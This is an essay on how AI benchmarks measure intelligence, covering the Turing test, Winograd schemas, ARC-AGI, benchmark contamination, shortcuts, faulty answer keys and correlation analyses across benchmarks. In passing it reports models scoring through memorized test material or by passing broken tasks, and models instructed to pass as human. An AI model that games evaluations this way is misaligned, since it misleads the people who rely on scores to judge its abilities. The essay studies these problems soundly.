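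Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won a game in an earlier match against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. He was surely right about Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess.

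In the late 1950s, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong by about thirty years, since no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. A forecaster who had predicted 1997 exactly but expected general intelligence to arrive at the same time would have made a worse mistake.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes and runs the standard version, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought that the questions could cover almost any field of human endeavor, and that people who couldn't tell the two apart would have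 no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Some critics thought the Turing test was too easy because human judges are fallible, while others thought it was too hard because the machine has to deceive and the person only has to be honest. The contests that the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored regularly from 1991 onward mostly supported the first group. In the first contest, each program kept to a single topic, and the winner's was "whimsical conversation", where a non sequitur can pass for a joke. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber complained in 1994 that the contest rewarded such tricks. Nobody won the larger prizes Loebner offered for a program that judges could not tell from a person.

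Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who produced 1,023 usable games of up to five minutes each. Some models received only a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages with some slang, and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the interrogators. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, which would be 50% if interrogators were guessing.

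| System | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so interrogators were right 27% of the time. That easily meets Turing's threshold, about 25 years after the date he predicted.

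The win rate is a poor measure of intelligence by Borsboom and colleagues' standard, which requires variations in an attribute to cause variations in the score. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions, yet interrogators chose the two as the human about equally often. Some picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The persona, a page of instructions about character and style, raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, partly by telling the model not to show much knowledge.

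Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures "humanlikeness". Their interrogators mostly treated it that way, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something.

The researchers deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that each verdict compares a machine with a real person, so the machine has to seem more human than that person does. This argument isn't fully convincing, because spelling and slang can decide the verdict when both witnesses give plausible answers. Linguistic style was the most common type of reason that interrogators gave.

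The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short chat. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland in which the final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, judges who were moderately good at spotting the machine could also have produced this result.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

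The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2011. He objected that Turing's test requires a machine to pretend to be a person, and that open conversation lets it joke and dodge questions. His test used short questions with two possible answers, so scoring it required no judges. For example, a machine has to say what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes it to the suitcase.

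The two versions differ by a single word, so a program should gain little from knowing which words tend to appear together. It seemed to need some common sense about objects and containers. Levesque developed the test with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, and they looked for sentences that people would find obvious but that statistics from large collections of text would not easily resolve. They thought that a machine that could answer such questions would very probably be thinking. (The forecasting site Metaculus later made both this test and a Turing test part of a question about when general AI would arrive.)

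In a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program got 58% of the answers right, when guessing would have produced about 45%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. These were large language models that developers had trained first on huge amounts of text and then on problems of this kind. Two of the paper's authors, Davis and Morgenstern, had championed the test. Kocijan and colleagues call the schemas a "surrogate task", and they count a better understanding of how such tasks relate to intelligence among the lasting benefits of the challenge.

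In *WinoGrande* (2019), Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to find out what the models had learned. They collected about 44,000 similar problems and used an algorithm to filter out those whose wording gave the answer away. Their best model scored 90% on Levesque's original problems but 79% on the new ones, on which people scored 94%. So part of the model's original score probably came from patterns of wording. But 79% is still far better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models could have scored above 90% on the original problems either by finding a way to do the task without common sense or by picking up some common sense from text. If they picked it up from text, Levesque was right about what the task requires and wrong only about where a machine could get it.

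### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at almost any fixed task through enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, he made a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle has its own rule. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, and no language.

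The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The early scores below come from its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the latest scores come from results the foundation had published by November 20, 2026.

| Version | Task | Early best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
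| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (best leading model at release) | 100% |

For years the first version seemed to work as Chollet intended. Language models got much better at other tasks, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a surprising advance and said that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. But in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* he denied that the benchmark was an "acid test" for AGI. He noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and suggested that it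 might score below 30% on the next version.

The foundation later began to distrust some of the high scores on the first two versions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. New puzzles may then closely resemble ones the model has trained on. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a puzzle in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's numbering of colors, which nobody had given it. Gemini 3 had therefore almost certainly trained on ARC material, but this doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

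ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI systems. The scoring rule divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that completed every level with three times as many actions as the baseline would therefore score only (1/3)², or about 11%. The 100% for humans means that for each game at least two of about ten testers completed every level, so it isn't a typical person's score.

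GPT-6 Astra was tested just over five months after the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other uses OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's reasoning between requests.

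*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on Astra's 99.9% score. Constantin points out that many reports compared this score with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. That comparison was unfair, but the article's title overstates the harness's role. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%, so most of the improvement came from the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with its developer's system and 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

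ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. In effect, the foundation treats passing the test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. This is consistent, but the foundation also wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that it wanted its official leaderboard to help the public sense how close AI was to human-level general intelligence. If a score of 0.5% was a sign that AI was far from that level, a score of 100% must be a sign that it is a good deal closer.

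### Unfair critics or poor tests

People stopped treating each of these tests as evidence of intelligence after machines passed it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this habit an "odd paradox." Others call it the *AI effect*, and a popular joke defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. People may do this because they want to keep a special place for humans, or because a process looks like "just computation" once someone understands it. The second would be a bad reason to withdraw credit, because neuroscientists may one day understand human thought equally well.

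The more charitable explanation is that people learned chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Nobody in 1958 knew that fast search and a well-tuned formula would be enough to beat a world champion. Once engineers proved it, there was no good reason to keep using chess as such a test. Cronbach and Meehl would have accepted this revision, as long as new data followed.

It helps to know whether anyone raised the objection in advance. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the possible trick 39 years before Deep Blue's victory, and philosophers were questioning the judgment of Turing's interrogators by the 1960s. Chollet denied that ARC-AGI-1 was an acid test just as a high score was bringing it the most attention, and ARC Prize says that it made the same point when it launched the third version. The Winograd case looks worse for the critics, since the designers believed they had largely prevented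 programs from passing by statistical methods. Advance objections are easy to make, though, and someone who says that passing any test will prove nothing can never be proved wrong. An objection therefore deserves more weight if the critic also names a result that *would* be convincing. ARC Prize partly does this by building new tests. The next one, which Faisal says it plans to release in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas.

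Close variants of a test are also informative. In the fall of 2026, two models had identical scores on ARC-AGI-1 and similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize lists very different results for them on the third version:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

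If the first two columns measured general intelligence, we would expect the models to do about equally well on the games. The list does not state which harness each model used, and a difference in harness could explain some of the gap. But the gap is a factor of 28, and switching harnesses only roughly halved the score of another model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Critics can abuse this method by using a variant that demands an additional ability. Inkling 2 Small's failure at games of exploration is a reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-1 measures general intelligence, but not a reason to doubt that the model can infer rules from examples. A fair variant changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the problems in *WinoGrande* or the language of the conversation in the Finnish study.

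By these standards, dropping chess as a test of intelligence was an honest correction, and the Turing test turned out to be a good test of something other than intelligence. Someone who gives no credit at all for the later ARC results can more plausibly be accused of the AI effect. GPT-6.2 scored at least 95% on all three versions of ARC, including one whose designers had worked hard to make every game unfamiliar.

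### Tasks that sceptics thought were out of reach

People who expect too little of AI often argue that a task T requires an ability A, that machines lack A, and that machines will therefore not do T. Hofstadter, for example, speculated that beating everyone at chess required general intelligence, so a program that only played chess would never do it. If machines can do T without A, this argument fails, and so does the optimist's argument that a machine that does T must have A. A forecaster who learns that a task has a shortcut should therefore expect machines to do it sooner, and should conclude less from their success.

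Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to a program from MIT. Dreyfus protested, with some justification, that he had been describing the programs of the day, not predicting what later ones could do. But he also argued that good players rely on an intuitive sense of where to look on the board, which rule-following programs would lack. People may play this way, but that was no reason to think a program couldn't win by looking almost everywhere on the board.

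Levesque and his colleagues chose sentences that they expected to defeat statistical techniques, but within eight years systems that had learned from the statistics of text were getting more than 90% right. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, the researchers who ran the Finnish Turing test admit that they were also wrong to expect Finland's language and culture to make it harder for the model to pass as human.

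The reversal on ARC-AGI-3 was faster than any of these. ARC-AGI-1 had remained difficult for AI systems for five years, and ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explained why two of the best models were still scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Push to Talk titled its article about the new benchmark *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. The ARC Prize Foundation scored systems on how few actions they needed, partly to penalize blind trial and error. By September, according to the foundation, Astra was using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

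AI scores are rising so fast that a sceptical paper can be out of date on the day it is published. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) cites the best 2025 competition score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 24%, to show that a system could know a great deal and still do very poorly on novel reasoning. But competitors had to work within tight computing limits, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes. Claude Fable 5, which was under no such limits, scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026.

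Sceptics can also go wrong by treating a failure as proof that an ability is missing. This inference needs a different premise, that any system with A would do T *under the conditions of the test*. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, since it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which did not retain the model's reasoning between moves. After OpenAI retained the reasoning and let the model condense long histories, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

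OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize had good reasons for its strict rules. When ARC Prize tested a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. In such a case, much of the intelligence may belong to the people who wrote the harness. But keeping a record of one's reasoning is useful in almost any task, and human players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

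## Whether a test covers the ability and nothing else

Anyone can learn a good deal about a test's validity by reading its questions before any system has answered them. A reader can check whether the questions leave out part of the ability and whether answering them requires anything besides that ability, which are the two threats to validity that Messick named.

### Defining and sampling the ability

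A test's designer should start by listing the situations the ability covers. For a purchasing agent, the list might include deals about price alone and deals about several issues at once. The designer then decides how much weight to give each kind and draws items at random from each. These weights affect the overall score. Suppose an agent wins 70% of the available surplus in price-only deals and 45% in multi-issue deals. On a benchmark with nine price-only games for every multi-issue game, it would score 67.5%. If a company's own deals are evenly split between the two kinds, the agent would average only 57.5% there, even though the benchmark was scored correctly. Finally, the designer checks what else the items require, such as a particular answer format.

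Designers often skip these steps, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite. Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and filtered them by keyword and with a language model. Then 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

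Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. In 12.3%, all the items came from data that was easy to get, and only 17.1% sampled at random for any part of the test. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

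Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. That count is generous, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. But a test can be good even if the paper doesn't argue for it. The percentages are also rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was on average only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

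Bean and colleagues use mathematics tests to show how a test's content limits the conclusions we can draw from it. Students take the AIME, an American competition exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark that reuses these questions won't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, instead requires several skills at once. Its designers said it took reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school math problems but are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

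### Whether a finite test can measure a general ability

Careful sampling may not be enough if the ability is supposed to be general. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a museum, from a *Sesame Street* picture book, that is billed as containing everything in the world. Grover visits rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads him outside.

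Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called the result a milestone toward general AI.

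Better curation could fix those problems. But Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset would be good enough, because every dataset is finite and reflects the time, place and choices of its makers. A general ability is supposed to work in situations that nobody listed, so adding more data doesn't help. They would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits and error analysis. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the same argument about general intelligence, which it describes as including the ability to innovate in ways nobody anticipated, and a fixed question with a known answer can hardly test for that.

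A random sample can support conclusions about a much larger population, which is how pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand. If a system succeeds on 80% of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a defined population, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 0.013. Its success rate on the whole population is then probably between 77.5% and 82.5%, however large that population is. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts bounded generalizations like this one if the sampling is defensible. For tasks that the sampling could not have produced, however, an evaluator needs evidence that the results carry over, and adding more subjects to the benchmark does not provide that evidence.

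Researchers can collect evidence of that kind. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes scales for rating what a task demands and what a model can do. Using 15 language models and 63 tasks, the researchers predicted which individual questions a model would get right. Their predictions were better than those of standard statistical methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

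Raji and colleagues are right that GLUE could not establish general language understanding, but their argument doesn't rule out using a finite test to support claims about questions outside it. Forecasters can ask whether anyone could define the full set of tasks a claim covers. That is possible for "grade-school math problems in English", but not for "language understanding".

### How scores rise without the ability

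A test can cover the intended ability and still let systems answer without using it. One cause is *contamination*, when a system's training data include the test's questions or answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a search for contamination in a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized about each problem. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the programmers had added in one fix after being given only a fragment of the problem's description. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how much this had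 raised their scores.

A test can also contain a *shortcut*, a way to reach the right answer without the ability. Multiple-choice questions often contain shortcuts because the wrong answers may be less plausible than the right answer. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, studied six benchmarks in which a model watches a video and then chooses an answer. They ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on the questions with and without the video. They also wrote a simple rule that picks an answer from the text alone, without any AI model.

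| Benchmark | Random guessing | Simple rule | Model without video | Model with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

On EgoSchema, the model answered almost half the questions correctly without being shown the videos. When the researchers gave it the video but hid the question and the options, its scores fell to roughly the level of random guessing, so the clues were in the text. Shuffling the options barely changed the scores with video, so the model is unlikely to have memorized only the letters of the correct answers. It could still have memorized the content of some answers. Piercy and colleagues do not claim to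 know how much of the score without video comes from memory and how much from sensible guessing.

A model that can guess an answer without the video may also be able to see it when the video is available, so 47.6 of the 80.6 points on EgoSchema aren't necessarily fake. Without the video, the model kept about 45% of its above-chance score on EgoSchema, but only 12% on the Perception Test. The Perception Test is therefore more useful than EgoSchema for following progress in video understanding.

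Removing the video is an *altered-item test*, in which researchers change a question so that the shortcut and the ability lead to different results. *WinoGrande* did this for Winograd schemas. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that recognizing a familiar answer no longer helps. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the names and other details in a document with fictitious ones. When this changed the correct answer, every model's reasoning score fell, by around 10% on questions that required inference. When the correct answer stayed the same, results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. This is roughly what we would expect if the models had relied partly on remembered facts.

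An altered question, like the later versions of ARC, can require an additional ability. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), adding a "none of the above" answer reduced accuracy by 66.3% in business ethics but only 18% in college mathematics. Someone who has solved an equation can see at once that the solution isn't listed. In ethics, people usually choose the best of several imperfect answers, and to reject them all they must also decide how good an answer has to be. Much of the drop in ethics may therefore have nothing to do with memorization. Giving the altered questions to people too is helpful, because if their scores fall just as much, the new questions are probably harder.

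### How scores fall despite the ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows or can do, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with babies. When psychologists show babies puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats in midair, as if surprised, which suggests they know that unsupported objects fall. They might seem not to know this when they drop their favorite toys without apparent concern, but they also have poor control of their hands.

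An AI system may score poorly on a test merely because of how it formats its answers. In one run of Q-Bench-Video without the video, the official scoring program gave Gemini 17.3%, while a more tolerant program gave the same answers 50.8%. Of the 868 answers, 562 were a letter in parentheses, which the official program did not accept. Random guessing would have earned 37.3%, so the low score should have raised suspicion. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports an even larger effect of format, with accuracy on one test changing by 64 points between multiple-choice and free-form answers.

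Faulty questions also hide ability, because a system that knows the right answer loses a point when the official key is wrong. Piercy and colleagues corrected 20.5% of the answers in LVBench's official key. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports an audit that disputed the official answer to 93 of 827 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. For example, one problem's hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. These problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who failed them all and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models' scores had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%.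 A forecaster could easily have mistaken this for a slowdown in AI programming, when the models had few fair problems left to solve. A score well above 84% would have been a reason to suspect contamination.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It did so after AI agents working with a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. Some tests rejected correct programs, while others accepted incomplete ones. The best score had by then reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, solving every sound task would have earned only 72.6%, so the top-scoring model must have passed quite a few broken ones. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but it was also candid about what its own model had memorized.

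A sound test can still underestimate a system if elicitation is weak. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers readily look for reasons to discount a model's success but seldom ask whether its failure has an incidental cause. In one study they discuss, people handled the grammar of deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen showed the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. A model that fails when it has to answer immediately may also succeed if it can write out its reasoning first.

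People can disagree about whether an obstacle in a test is incidental to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Both explanations fit the drop in scores. A fair way to choose between them is to give the models a tool for counting and see whether they still fail, which would show that counting was not the main problem.

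This defense of a system could excuse any failure unless its defenders name an obstacle that someone can remove. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with humans. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than the fact that other chimpanzees don't speak. Firestone draws a similar conclusion about the image-recognition networks of 2018. On one problem that asked whether two shapes were the same, people needed six examples, while the best network still did little better than guessing after a million. Firestone could find no difference in eyesight, answer options or choice of images that would explain this.

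Help given to an AI during a test must not do what the test is meant to measure. Supplying a counting tool is fair if the construct is reasoning by analogy, but not if it also includes keeping track of positions. Some of the software that researchers built for ARC-AGI-3 may have done part of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

### One success or one failure

Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem only 1% of the time. If its developer makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success to show the public is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A critic who tries 100 problems on a system that succeeds 99% of the time has the same chance of finding a failure to post online. Readers can't tell from either example how good the system is unless they know how many attempts went unreported.

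A single failure can be weak evidence even if nobody has selected it. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely that a system has or lacks an ability. The test is poor, so a system with the ability would fail it 60% of the time, and one without it would fail 90% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is still

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

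If the testers fix the scoring and provide suitable tools, so that a system with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure reduces the probability to 10%. Running the original test again would help much less, because a scoring program that rejects parentheses will reject them every time.

A single genuine success refutes the claim that no machine can do a task, and a single failure refutes the claim that a system never makes a certain mistake. Sometimes one result is all anyone needs, such as when an agent on trial agrees to a kind of contract that a company must never sign.

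## Whether scores correlate as the ability predicts

Reading a test's questions shows what might affect the scores, and researchers can find out what does by giving many tests to many systems and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If two tests both measure planning, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Such agreement is *convergent evidence*. The two planning tests should also agree more with each other than with a test of humor, which is *discriminant evidence*. A nomological network predicts both, but researchers can look for them with little theory.

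### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that a test score depends on the test's format as well as the trait it measures. Scores on two questionnaires may correlate because both measure the same trait, or because some people say yes to everything. Similarity that comes from a shared format is called a *method effect*. To detect method effects, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations in a single table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

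Suppose researchers test many AI models on negotiation and planning. In the multiple-choice tests, a model picks the best counteroffer or the best schedule from a list. In the free-text tests, it writes its own, and another AI model grades the result. The correlations (invented for this example) are:

| | Negotiation, multiple choice | Planning, multiple choice | Negotiation, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
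| Planning, multiple choice | .70 | | |
| Negotiation, free text | .35 | .30 | |
| Planning, free text | .30 | .35 | .70 |

The correlation of .35 between the two negotiation tests gives little support to either, because it is barely higher than the .30 between tests that share neither ability nor format and only half the .70 between tests of different abilities in the same format. The multiple-choice planning score accounts for 49% (.70²) of the variation in models' multiple-choice negotiation scores, while the free-text negotiation score accounts for only 12% (.35²).

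We can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from a particular ability if we assume that each score is the sum of four independent parts: something common to all four tests, the ability, the format, and a remainder. The correlation between two tests is then the share of variation that comes from the parts they have in common. Tests that differ in both ability and format correlate .30, so the part common to all tests accounts for 30%. A shared ability raises the correlation to .35, so the ability accounts for 5%. A shared format raises it to .70, so the format accounts for 40%. The remaining 25% is noise or specific to one test. Because the ability accounts for only 5%, it would be misleading to call either negotiation test a "negotiation benchmark".

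Campbell and Fiske found that scores on real tests often fit the predicted pattern of correlations poorly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a study of rats, measures of hunger and thirst from an activity wheel correlated .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting.

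A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with scores on tests of something else. In the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, scores on the sense of humor section correlated about .30 with two other sections, on remembering faces and recognizing moods. They correlated more strongly with two parts of a separate test of mental alertness, at .48 for reading comprehension and .40 for vocabulary. The humor section apparently measured how well people understood what they read.

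What counts as a method effect depends on the tester's purpose. If negotiating well includes writing good messages, scores on a free-text test should depend on writing skill. When two tests of an ability disagree, Campbell and Fiske allow that one or both tests may be bad, or that the ability may not be a single thing. Discriminant evidence is also never complete, because showing that a negotiation test differs from a planning test does not show that it differs from a reading comprehension test.

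### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Seventeen benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 tested aspects of safety such as bias. Because the papers introducing the benchmarks describe their aims inconsistently, the researchers grouped them under eleven broad concepts. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed.

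They dropped four benchmarks on which the top model barely beat the median one, and four on which the rankings seemed to depend on following the answer format, leaving 48. One of the second four required a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Some pairs of refusal or bias benchmarks were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The average correlation within a concept was .29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

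But with summarization excluded, the average correlation between benchmarks for different capabilities was the same, to two decimal places, as between benchmarks for the same capability. A reasoning benchmark predicted a model's rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark. These benchmarks therefore can't distinguish reasoning from knowledge in these models, although the two may still be different abilities.

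BBQ, a popular test of social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of .15 (95% confidence interval .07 to .23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A forecaster who saw these scores improve could easily conclude that models had become less biased when they had only become better at reasoning.

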